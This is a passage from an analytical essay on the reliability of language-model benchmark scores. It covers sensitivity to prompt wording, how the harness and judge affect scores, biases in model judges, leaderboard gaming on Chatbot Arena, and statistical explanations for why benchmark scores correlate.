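A model's lowest score across wordings may not need a separate measure if it rises with accuracy. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that wording stops mattering once a model has mastered a task. They ran nine open models on six datasets in 24 configurations, which varied the phrasing, the number of solved examples and the temperature. They counted a model as consistent on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency.

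More accurate models were also more consistent when a task was reworded, and not only because a model that is nearly always right has few chances to be inconsistent. On a test of whether film reviews are positive or negative, models scored 95% to 97% and were consistent on 81% to 94% of the reviews. If their errors had fallen at random, they would have been consistent on only 33% to 54%. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), a study of 132,000 prompt variations, similarly reports that prompts with higher average performance were more stable when their style changed.

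Models with similar accuracy sometimes differ in how consistently they answer reworded questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, two versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss were within one point of each other in accuracy, but the larger one was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller one on 56%. A buyer who saw only their accuracy would have no reason to prefer the larger model, even though it was much more consistent.

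### Failure to understand, memorised wording or faulty scoring

A score may fall after rewording because the model did not understand the new version, because it had memorised the old one, or because the evaluator marked correct answers as wrong. Each cause would produce a different pattern of results.

If faulty scoring causes the drop in scores, the drop should disappear when a person or a good judge marks the same replies again. The results of Hua and colleagues suggest that faulty scoring was a major cause of instability in older models. It explains little of the drop in *Humanity's First Exam*. When Kelly and colleagues had a second model review the wrong answers, it flagged only about 3% of them as potentially correct.

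Lunardi and colleagues took the most probable next piece of text as each model's answer, which may have affected their results. The six weakest models scored almost the same as each other on every benchmark, for example 22% on ARC-Challenge and 23% on MMLU. We would expect this if each model always picked the same option number. Such a model would be perfectly consistent across paraphrases, so consistency is only useful alongside accuracy.

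If models have memorised the original wording of a question, they should do better on it than on any paraphrase, and the paraphrases should be about equally hard. Lunardi and colleagues found that most models did do better on the original wordings, and that average accuracy was 54% on both the first and the last paraphrase. Memorisation should also have a larger effect on older benchmarks, which have had more time to enter training data. The trend was in that direction but was not statistically significant, and there were only six benchmarks.

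The paraphrases may also have been slightly worse questions. Lunardi and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to avoid negations when paraphrasing, which could distort a question that asks which option is *not* true. Their results are therefore consistent with memorisation but don't establish it.

Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions, so models couldn't have memorised them from an older benchmark. The leading models also scored about the same on the originals as on the variants. But models can memorise famous puzzles and misapply them. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a question or accepted a false premise instead of accounting for the changed detail.

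Failure to understand is the best explanation when the question is new, the marking is right and the model's working contains a relevant mistake. Subtracting the small kiwis is an example. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) provides further evidence from logic puzzles. Reordering a puzzle's statements can't change the answer, but it significantly changed the accuracy of reasoning models. In one type of puzzle, shuffling the statements improved accuracy, perhaps because it broke up misleading groups of them. Memorised wording is an unlikely cause because a program generated the puzzles.

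Today's leading models often fail because they misperceive the image rather than misread the text. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow points. The models usually solved the other questions in the same family, so they seem to have the ability but use it unreliably.

### Averaging over wordings

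Rewording a task can reverse a comparison between two models if its effects are large enough relative to the gap between them. Suppose one model averages 80 and another 77 over all reasonable wordings, and each model's score has a standard deviation of 4 points across wordings. If an evaluator tests each model with one independently chosen wording, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 4 × √2, or about 5.7 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the weaker model will score higher about 30% of the time.

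Averaging over *n* wordings for each model divides the standard deviation by √*n*.

| Wordings per model | Chance that the weaker model looks better |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 20 | 1% |

Using the same wording for both models also helps, but only to the extent that the wording affects them alike. A single shared wording gives the wrong order about 5% of the time if its effects on the two models have a correlation of 0.9, but 30% of the time if the correlation is zero, the same as with separate wordings. Sclar and colleagues found only weak correlations between models, so evaluators who rely on one fixed format gain little from using it for every model.

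Better scoring may prevent more ranking errors than extra wordings would. If the standard deviation across wordings were 1 point instead of 4, testing each model on one wording would give the wrong order only about 2% of the time. When Hua and colleagues used a judge to score ARC-Challenge answers, many of the standard deviations were 1 point or less. Their results on that benchmark were similar with 12 templates and with more than 100, so evaluators may not need a very large collection.

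An average is not the right summary for every purpose. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the average for developers who want to know how well a model copes with varied instructions. For a company that will build one fixed prompt into its product, they recommend the model's best score across wordings. The choice can matter a great deal. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B was joint first by its best wording, with 74%, but averaged only 17%. For products in which users write their own prompts, Mizrahi and colleagues propose

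best score × (1 − (best score − average score)),

which gives Falcon-7B about 32%. The formula rewards a high best score and penalises a large gap between the best score and the average.

Even a precise average doesn't show whether a model answers consistently when questions are reworded. Two models can both average 80% on 100 questions if one solves the same 80 in every wording and the other has an 80% chance of solving each question with each new wording. Romanou and colleagues distinguish such models by splitting the variation in right and wrong answers into differences between questions and differences between wordings of the same question. Wording accounted for up to half of the variation for a given model. The true share may be lower, because they ran each test only once and couldn't separate the effect of wording from chance.

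An index built from many benchmarks averages over many wordings, even if each benchmark uses only one. If rewording shifts a model's score by 4 points on each of ten benchmarks, independently and in either direction, it shifts the equally weighted average by only about 1.3 points. Rewording would then reverse a three-point lead about 5% of the time. It can therefore change the order of models with similar scores, but it is unlikely to put a weak model above a strong one.

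The exact value of the index is less reliable than a model's rank. Typos and unfamiliar phrasing tend to lower scores on every benchmark, so averaging doesn't remove the loss. If a regulator set a threshold of 80, a model could score above it on tidy benchmark questions and below it on the messages people actually write, even if its rank stayed the same.

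## How scores depend on who runs and grades the test

Two organisations can give the same model the same questions and still report different scores, because each chooses its own software and marking method. Like rewording the questions, these choices can shift all models' scores by about the same amount or affect some models more than others.

### Three ways to mark MMLU

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the gap to evaluators' use of three programs, which gave the models nearly identical prompts but marked the answers differently.

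The original program, by the benchmark's designers, took the most probable of the letters A, B, C and D as the answer. Stanford's version, HELM, took whatever the model was most likely to write next, so a model that would have written "Zygote" instead of a letter got no point. The Harness, from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of the complete answers, letter and text together. The table shows the scores (in per cent) of five of the eight models that Hugging Face tested.

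| Model | Original | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

LLaMA 65B was 8 points ahead of Falcon 40B with the original program and 4 points behind it with the Harness. No fixed correction could convert one set of scores into the other, because the Harness lowered the scores of the strongest models and raised those of the weakest. The broad order of the models was more stable than their scores, with a rank correlation of about 0.90 between the HELM and Harness rankings of all eight.

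EleutherAI's volunteers later changed the Harness to match the original program, but published MMLU scores remained hard to compare. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) introduced a separate leaderboard where every model gets the same simple prompts.

### Software, settings and hosting

Multiple-choice tests are now less sensitive to details such as the prompt and temperature. When Epoch AI ran OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures, the model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The test has only 198 questions, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

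Evaluators have more choices to make when they test agents, which take many steps and use tools. They choose the software around the model, which determines what tools the model has, what it sees after each step and when it must stop. Epoch AI reports that switching this software changes the result on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the open model Kimi K2 Thinking.

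The company that hosts an open model also affects its score. Epoch AI ran several open models through different hosting companies and found that some returned empty replies or cut them off early. One host never received the setting for reasoning effort, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. Such faults affected newer models more than established ones, which is a problem for evaluators who want to publish results soon after a release. Epoch AI doesn't normally count failed requests as wrong answers, as it did in this experiment, so its published scores should be less affected.

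The evaluator METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. When METR moved from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a system developed by the UK AI Security Institute, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives the estimated time horizons from both systems in minutes.

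| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose by a third, but its success rates in the two setups didn't differ significantly when compared task by task. Only GPT-4o and o3 showed significant differences, and both did better with Vivaria. The ranking of the five models didn't change. On a larger set of tasks, the three models that METR ran in both setups had almost the same time horizons in each, including 116 and 119 minutes for o3.

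Running a model in its developer's own software does not always raise its score. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex did no better than METR's default software when running Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

Models with closer scores are harder to rank. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reanalysed 22,198 attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing computer commands. The data covered 17 models and six test setups. The effect of the setup varied by model, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The leaderboard's published margins of error reflect only repeated runs of the same tasks, and they did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also accounted for the choice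 of tasks and setup, the margins overlapped for all 16 pairs.

A small average effect can also hide large effects on individual models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* found that the setup explained only 0.5% of the variation in safety results. But one setup, which splits a question into parts and sends them to the model separately, made Claude Opus 4.6 do 16.8 points worse on a test of whether models flatter users, and made Llama 4 do 18.8 points better. The software dropped the multiple-choice options from most of the parts, so it changed the questions as well as how the models worked on them.

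The questions that separate models of similar ability may be especially sensitive to the setup. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) ran every model on every question in 26 configurations and recorded which answers switched between right and wrong. Answers tended to switch more on questions that separated models better, although the correlation was only 0.28. One likely reason is that a model gets the same result in any setup on questions that are much too easy or much too hard for it, while small details can change its result on questions near its level, which are also the ones that separate it from similar models. Evaluators who shorten a benchmark by keeping the questions that best separate models may therefore make its scores more dependent on the setup.

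### The two setups for ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 has produced one of the largest recent gaps in scores between setups. It consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, and its scores depend on how many actions a model needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, originally gave every model the same minimal software.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that this software lowered its models' scores. The software discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also deleted the oldest moves when the record became too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

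ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for a later model in both setups. Its best score was 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software adapted to OpenAI's models. Reasoning effort also mattered much more with the standard software, where the score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapted software, the model scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort level. The gap persisted in November 2026, when GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapted software, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), and 70.3% with the standard software, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

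ARC Prize now publishes both scores. It considers the standard setup fairer for comparing developers, because every model gets the same information and must itself select what to write down. The adapted setup shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. OpenAI recommends this kind of test because it is closer to how people use its products.

Both arguments have force, but neither setup measures only the model. Using identical software for every model puts a model at a disadvantage if its developer trained it to rely on reasoning that the software deletes. Adapted software differs between developers, so a comparison partly measures the software. Anyone building an index has to choose one of the two scores or combine them. If ARC-AGI-3 were one of ten equally weighted benchmarks, choosing one score over the other would change GPT-6.2 Astra's average by 3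 points.

### Models as judges

When a language model judges free-form answers, evaluators show it the question, the answer and a set of criteria, sometimes with a correct answer. The judge scores the answer, for example from 0 to 5, or chooses the better of two answers.

Language models judge answers accurately when there is a clear fact to check. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models decide whether the answers to 600 questions were correct. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, and reducing their reasoning effort made no difference. The choice of judge mattered more than the prompt or the rating scale.

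Quality scores are less steady. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small OpenAI models score the same answers to 29 questions 50 times each, and 44.7% of the variation in scores came from the judges scoring the same answer differently. Averaging over many questions removes most of this noise. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, repeated runs of one judge on 200 cases per task were steady enough to tell strong models from weak ones, but the remaining uncertainty was about as large as the typical gap between adjacent models in the ranking.

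Repeating a run can't reveal a consistent bias. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured three suspected biases.

Answer order had a large effect on which system won. Four judges compared the answers of 12 systems with those of GPT-4o mini, once with each answer first. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, which is more than the median improvement of 7.0 points in 53 published comparisons of this kind. The advantage varied between systems and reached 25 points for one of them, so it is fairer to judge each pair in both orders and average the results than to put every system first.

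Longer answers also scored higher. On three public sets of questions, length accounted for 13% to 17% of the variance between systems. Some of this may be justified, since a longer answer can be more complete. On questions that specified the format and length, the correlation between length and score disappeared.

Judges' preference for their own answers was real but small. It explained at most 4.8% of the variance due to judges favouring different systems.

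A judge's prompt can matter a lot for one judge and hardly at all for another. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), the choice of judge accounted for 8.7% of the variance in scores, the prompting strategy for 1.2%, and the interaction between them for 5.6%. Google's Gemma 27B graded much more harshly than the other judges with the simplest prompt, but similarly to them with the rest. A report that names the judge but not its prompt may therefore omit important information.

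Model judges can also agree with one another without agreeing with experts. Anand compared them with three experts who had rated 16 systems that summarise articles. Using nine judges and 50 articles instead of one judge and ten articles raised the reliability of the ranking from 0.71 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Agreement with the experts improved much less, with the share of pairs of systems placed in the experts' order rising from about 80% to about 86%. The judges identified only 23% to 32% of the experts' top three systems, compared with 19% expected from picking at random. The experts disagreed with one another more than the judges did, so some of the mismatch may be due to the experts.

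### Public votes

Chatbot Arena avoids model judges by letting visitors enter their own requests and vote on the answers. A statistical model then turns the votes into ratings. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, the chance that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + 10^−((*R*_A − *R*_B)/400)),

where *R*_A and *R*_B are their ratings. This is the Rasch curve with different units and with the opponent's rating in place of the question's difficulty. A lead of 100 points means that A should win 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points means 51%. Because the analyst fits all the ratings together, two models can be compared even if they have never met, just as overlapping benchmarks link models that took different tests.

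When models are ranked by people's votes, a small lead can depend on a handful of votes. Messing cites a finding by Huang and colleagues (2026) that removing 0.003% of the votes, or three in every 100,000, was enough to change which model ranked first. This is a worst case, because the votes removed were the most influential ones. Removing the same number at random would rarely change the leader.

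Developers can also exploit chance. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues (2025), reported that Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before launch and published only the best result. If 27 variants are equally good, the luckiest will on average score about two standard deviations above its true rating. Messing estimates that this adds about 10 Elo points for a model with 3,464 votes, the median at launch. The advantage shrinks as votes accumulate. Some of a winning variant's lead may also be real, since a developer may try many variants to find a better one.

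Singh and colleagues also raised a problem that more votes wouldn't fix. As Messing summarises their results, companies with proprietary models received 61.4% of all the voting data, and access to such data could raise performance on Arena-style requests by up to 112%, without a matching gain on other benchmarks. A developer may therefore get a high rating by learning what Arena visitors like, without making its model more capable in general.

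Replacing the voters with one model judge would make the problem of chance worse. Messing estimates that the best of 27 variants would gain 41 points if one judge with one prompt did the scoring, because extra comparisons don't remove that judge's quirks. Averaging over three judges and five prompts would cut the gain to 7 points. The averaging also raised agreement with individual voters from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges scored each answer separately.

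### Which differences standardisation removes

Evaluators often respond to these problems by using the same questions, setup and judge for every model. In an invented example of what this achieves, two judges score the same answers from three models.

| Model | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 66 | 73 |
| Q | 74 | 70 | 72 |
| R | 62 | 56 | 59 |
| Average | 72 | 64 | 68 |

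The overall average is 68. P's average is 5 points higher, and judge 1's scores are 4 points higher than average, so without an interaction P would score 68 + 5 + 4 = 77 from judge 1. Judge 1 actually gives P 80, which is 3 points more than expected. By the same calculation, judge 1 gives Q 2 points less than expected.

Suppose one laboratory reports model P's score from judge 1 and another reports model Q's score from judge 2. P appears to lead by 10 points, but 8 of those arise because judge 2 is stricter. Using one judge for both models removes those 8 points, but the result still depends on the judge. P leads by 6 points with judge 1 and trails by 4 with judge 2, and standardising on one judge gives no way to tell which result is closer to the truth.

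| Source of variation | Does using the same questions and judge remove it from comparisons? |
|---|---|
| Some questions are harder | Yes |
| Some judges are stricter | Yes |
| A judge is stricter on some questions | Yes |
| A model does better on some questions | No, but more questions reduce it |
| A judge favours some models | No, only more judges reduce it |
| Three-way interactions and chance | No, but more questions or judges reduce them |

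The "yes" answers apply only to comparisons between models, not to comparisons between a score and a fixed threshold.

*CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes more than 94% of the variance in a benchmark result to differences in judges' strictness when one judge scores one set of answers. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, Messing attributes 43.8% to the choice of judge. Both figures mostly reflect judges scoring all models higher or lower, which cancels out when models are compared using the same judge. Messing's analysis doesn't estimate how far judges favour particular models, so it can't show how often a new judge would change the ranking.

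When a test is graded with an answer key instead of a judge, most of the variance comes from differences between questions. On MMLU, Messing found that these differences accounted for about 80% of the variance and prompts for only 2.7%. The 2.7% figure excludes a prompt that didn't ask for a letter and led to many cut-off answers. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the share due to prompts to 70%.

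Anand did measure judges' preferences for particular systems, using about 350,000 judgments of 42 systems. Each system was one of 14 models with one of three prompt configurations. If *V*_S is the variance between systems and *V*_SJ is the variance due to judges favouring different systems, then the reliability of a ranking by one judge can't exceed

*V*_S / (*V*_S + *V*_SJ),

however many questions the evaluator adds. If *V*_S is 4 and *V*_SJ is 1, the limit is 0.80 with one judge. A second judge halves *V*_SJ and raises the limit to 0.89.

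With six current models as possible judges, the limit was 0.80 on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, and 0.92 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. It was lower when Anand included an old judge and a deliberately weak one. Asking judges to choose between two answers instead of scoring each one raised the limit to 0.99, though that experiment covered only 11 systems. One good judge can therefore be enough to tell broadly different systems apart. But when two systems were neighbours in the top ten, with true scores about 0.01 apart on the five-point scale, one judge put them in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time, hardly better than chance.

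The same data are some of the best evidence for the view that a score describes a model in a particular setting, though how much the setting matters depends on the benchmark. The prompt configuration accounted for 55.7% of the variance between systems on MT-Bench, more than the choice of model did, and 26.1% on Arena-Hard. It accounted for none of the variance on questions that Anand had selected because they separated systems well.

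Averaging many benchmarks into an index reduces the effect of an unlucky wording more than the effect of a biased judge. Independent errors from different wordings, or from different judges, largely cancel out. But if one judge graded every benchmark and favoured a model by 3 points each time, the average would be 3 points too high. A panel of judges helps most when its members come from different developers. In a test of five open models as judges, Anand found that judges from different model families disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same family. Several judges from one family may therefore largely share preferences.

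## Why benchmark scores are correlated

Different benchmarks rank models similarly, even though they use different wordings, software and judges. One explanation is that each model has a single underlying ability that every benchmark measures. If so, a model with a high capability number should also do well on tasks nobody has tested. Another explanation is that developers improve many separate abilities at the same time. In that case, the number would be a poor guide to any ability they neglected.

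Finding a general factor doesn't show which explanation is right. Whenever all the correlations between tests are positive, the first component gives every test a positive weight, whatever caused the correlations. It also tends to explain a large share of the variance. In a simulation in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), a computer generated random positive correlations between five imaginary tests a thousand times. A single factor explained 47% of the variance on average, although no underlying ability had produced the correlations.

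### Four explanations from human testing

Psychologists have argued about the same problem since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Spearman proposed that a grade in English, for example, is the sum of a general ability, a skill specific to English, and chance. A grade in maths contains the same general ability, so the two grades correlate. Each grade's correlation with the general ability is called its loading, and the correlation between the two grades is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 give a correlation of 0.48. After an analyst allows for the general ability, no correlation between the grades should remain. That was roughly true of Spearman's own data, but not of larger and more varied data sets.

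Psychologists led by Louis Thurstone developed models with several abilities. Tests can still correlate in such a model if each draws on more than one ability. Suppose that verbal and numerical ability are unrelated and vary equally. One test score is 0.8 times verbal ability plus 0.6 times numerical ability, and another is 0.6 times verbal ability plus 0.8 times numerical ability. The correlation between the tests is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. Only a purely verbal test and a purely numerical one would show that the abilities are unrelated. Benchmark scores may correlate for the same reason, since the ADeLe ratings suggest that many benchmarks require a mixture of abilities.

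Godfrey Thomson showed that tests could correlate without any broad abilities at all, an idea that Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, date to 1914. Suppose the mind contains a very large number of tiny, independent processes, which Thomson called bonds, and each test uses a random sample of them. Two tests then correlate because their samples overlap. If there are 1,000 bonds, a test that uses 640 of them and a test that uses 360 will share about 230. Their correlation is

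230 / √(640 × 360) = 0.48,

the same as in the example of Spearman's theory. More generally, if the tests use shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the bonds, the expected correlation is √(*p*₁*p*₂).

*g, a Statistical Myth* simulates 1,000 people with 2,766 independent abilities and gives them 11 tests. Each test score is the sum of between 232 and 882 of those abilities. One factor explained 48% of the variance in the scores, even though only three abilities contributed to every test, and a standard statistical check found no need for a second factor. The 48% was unusually high, as the average over a thousand repetitions was 29%.

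Thomson's theory would require each benchmark to use a large share of a language model's processes. If every benchmark used the same share, the correlation between benchmarks would equal that share, so the mean correlation of 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found would require a share of about 73%. In *A Gaggle of g's*, Tredoux (2025) makes the more basic objection that bonds able to contribute to any test are already pieces of a general ability. Thomson's theory also predicts that brain damage causes general impairments, but it sometimes causes very specific ones.

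In the most recent of the four theories, abilities start out independent and strengthen one another as they develop. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, give the example of short-term memory, which helps children develop better strategies for thinking, while better strategies make memory more efficient. In their equations, each ability eventually settles at

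*x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + *M* × (the sum of all the other abilities),

where *K*ᵢ is the level that the ability would reach alone and *M* is the strength of the help. They simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities and drew every *K* independently. With *M* at zero, the abilities were uncorrelated. With *M* at only 0.05, the correlations were close to 0.5 and a single factor fitted the data well. A separate simulation with a real common cause gave almost the same correlations.

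Better statistics can't always settle such a dispute. *Measuring mental capacity* compares Spearman's theory with Thomson's and concludes that the two are statistically indistinguishable even though they imply very different accounts of how the brain works.

### "Deep" and "contingent" worlds

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds in which language models' benchmark scores would be correlated. In the "deep" world, one ability governs how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of this work and the scores still rise together.

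AI systems have differed in how general their abilities are. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person but couldn't do anything else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the scores behind the ECI. It included benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and used the best score when a model had several reasoning settings. The first component captured about half of the variance. The weights Epoch AI lists for this component are all positive and range from 0.19 to 0.30, so no small group of benchmarks dominated it.

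The first component was far larger than random data of the same shape would produce, the second was borderline, and the rest were consistent with noise. The second component's largest benchmark weights were as follows.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Using a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | 0.33 |
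| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level maths | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting motion from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

The five models with the highest values on this component were all versions of Claude, which is why Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness". The five with the lowest were all OpenAI models, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o. The component could therefore equally reflect a difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's priorities.

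Epoch AI had to fill gaps in the score matrix before running this analysis. It used a nearest-neighbour method, which estimates a missing score from the five models with the most similar known scores and gives the closest ones the most weight. Before averaging, Epoch AI stretched the scale near 0% and 100%, where a small difference in score can reflect a large difference in ability. These estimates probably make the models look more alike than they are, because if a model had an unusual weakness on a benchmark it never took, the method would still give it a score close to those of similar models.

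Epoch AI regards Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which may be better evidence, because they would have less need to do so if one ability determined performance on every task. But that training might still improve other skills too.

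### Mixing models of different dates

Two unrelated abilities can appear closely related if both improve over time. The table shows eight hypothetical models, four from 2024 and four from 2026.

| Model | Released | Chemistry | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 2024 | 30 | 40 |
| C | 2024 | 40 | 30 |
| D | 2024 | 40 | 40 |
| E | 2026 | 60 | 60 |
| F | 2026 | 60 | 70 |
| G | 2026 | 70 | 60 |
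| H | 2026 | 70 | 70 |

Among the models of either year, knowing the chemistry score doesn't help to predict the coding score, so the correlation is zero. Across all eight models it is 0.9. Each score consists of a part due to the date, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and an independent part with a standard deviation of 5. Only the first part is common to both subjects, so the correlation is

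15² / (15² + 5²) = 225 / 250 = 0.9.

The first principal component accounts for 95% of the variance in the scores across all eight models but only 50% across the four from 2026, which is the lowest possible share with two benchmarks.

Krakauer tested how much of the correlation between real benchmarks comes from release dates. For 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, the first component captured 90% of the variance. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only the differences from the line. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. With that trend removed, the first component still captured 77%, and every pair of benchmarks still correlated positively, at 0.71 on average. Release dates therefore explain only part of the correlation between these benchmarks, whereas they explain all of it in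 the invented example.

Krakauer also divided the models into four periods and analysed each separately, using MMLU, two maths benchmarks and a coding benchmark.

| Period | Models | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer argues that specialisation caused the fall from 92% to 64%. In 2023, every developer was building larger models and training them on more data. Later, some developers concentrated on coding and others on models that reason at length before answering.

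The last figure is very weak evidence because it rests on four models. With so few, even random scores would give the first component about 60% of the variance on average. The fall from 92% to 80% is slightly better supported, but it could also have other causes. The second period lasted 13 months and the third only six, so the models in the third had less time to diverge in overall ability. MMLU was also close to saturation by then, which gives chance more influence on the models' ranking. The second component was no larger than random data would produce in any of Krakauer's analyses.

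Krakauer also reports that most correlations turn negative once the first component is removed, and interprets this as a trade-off between abilities. The remaining correlations average −0.24, which is not evidence of a trade-off because removing the component would produce about the same average by itself. The first component is close to a plain average of the five benchmarks, and what remains of a model's scores after subtracting their average must add up to about zero. A model that is above its average on one benchmark therefore has to be below it on others. With five benchmarks, this alone makes the remaining correlations average about −0.25.

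### Giving every model the same preparation

Models also differ in how well their training has prepared them for a particular test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) point out that developers increasingly include material relevant to benchmark tasks in a model's early training. The material doesn't contain the test questions, so this isn't cheating, but it can make one family of models look better than another that was trained on less of it.

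Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, removed this advantage by training every model on the same examples before each test. They used 61 open models with up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks that come with training examples. They trained a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, 1,464 in all, and tested each copy on that benchmark's test questions.

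The benchmarks agreed much more closely after this preparation. The average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so, ignoring ties, the average share of model pairs that two benchmarks ranked in the same order rose from 76% to 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The largest change was for NQ-Open, a test of factual questions, whose average tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. The first principal component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) also brought the rankings on two maths benchmarks closer together, using a preparation method that needs no training examples.

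These results are hard to reconcile with the strictest version of either hypothesis. If the correlation were purely deep, developers could not raise a model's score on one benchmark without raising the rest, so unequal preparation could not have changed the rankings. A purely contingent correlation would mean that a model's ability on each task depends only on the work done for that task. Giving every model the same practice should then have removed a reason for the rankings to agree. Instead they agreed more, so some general property of a model must affect how well it does after practice.

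That property may be a capacity to learn rather than an ability that the model uses in every task, which is why Zhang and colleagues call it "potential". It matters more to a company that plans to train a model further than to someone who will use it as released.

The study is also limited as evidence about today's leading models because it included none of them and used mostly multiple-choice tests. Zhang and colleagues left out five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models failed to improve with training. They left out another because its ranking of the models before training ran opposite to the rankings on nearly all the others. They blame an odd prompt for the mismatch, but leaving out benchmarks with conflicting rankings makes the evidence for a single dimension look stronger.

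### Model size, shared data and the choice of benchmarks

Much of the agreement that Zhang and colleagues found comes from comparing large models with small ones. The table shows the average Kendall's tau they found between benchmarks when they compared only models of similar size.

| Parameters (billions) | As released | After equal preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
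| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

For models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, two benchmarks put only about 64% of pairs of models in the same order even after equal preparation, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the groups contain few models, and models of the same size have similar scores, so chance affects their order more. But the pattern fits another of the study's findings, that the first component rises with training computation. Benchmarks agreed little on the Yi models, which were all trained with similar amounts of computation, either before or after preparation (0.25 and 0.30).

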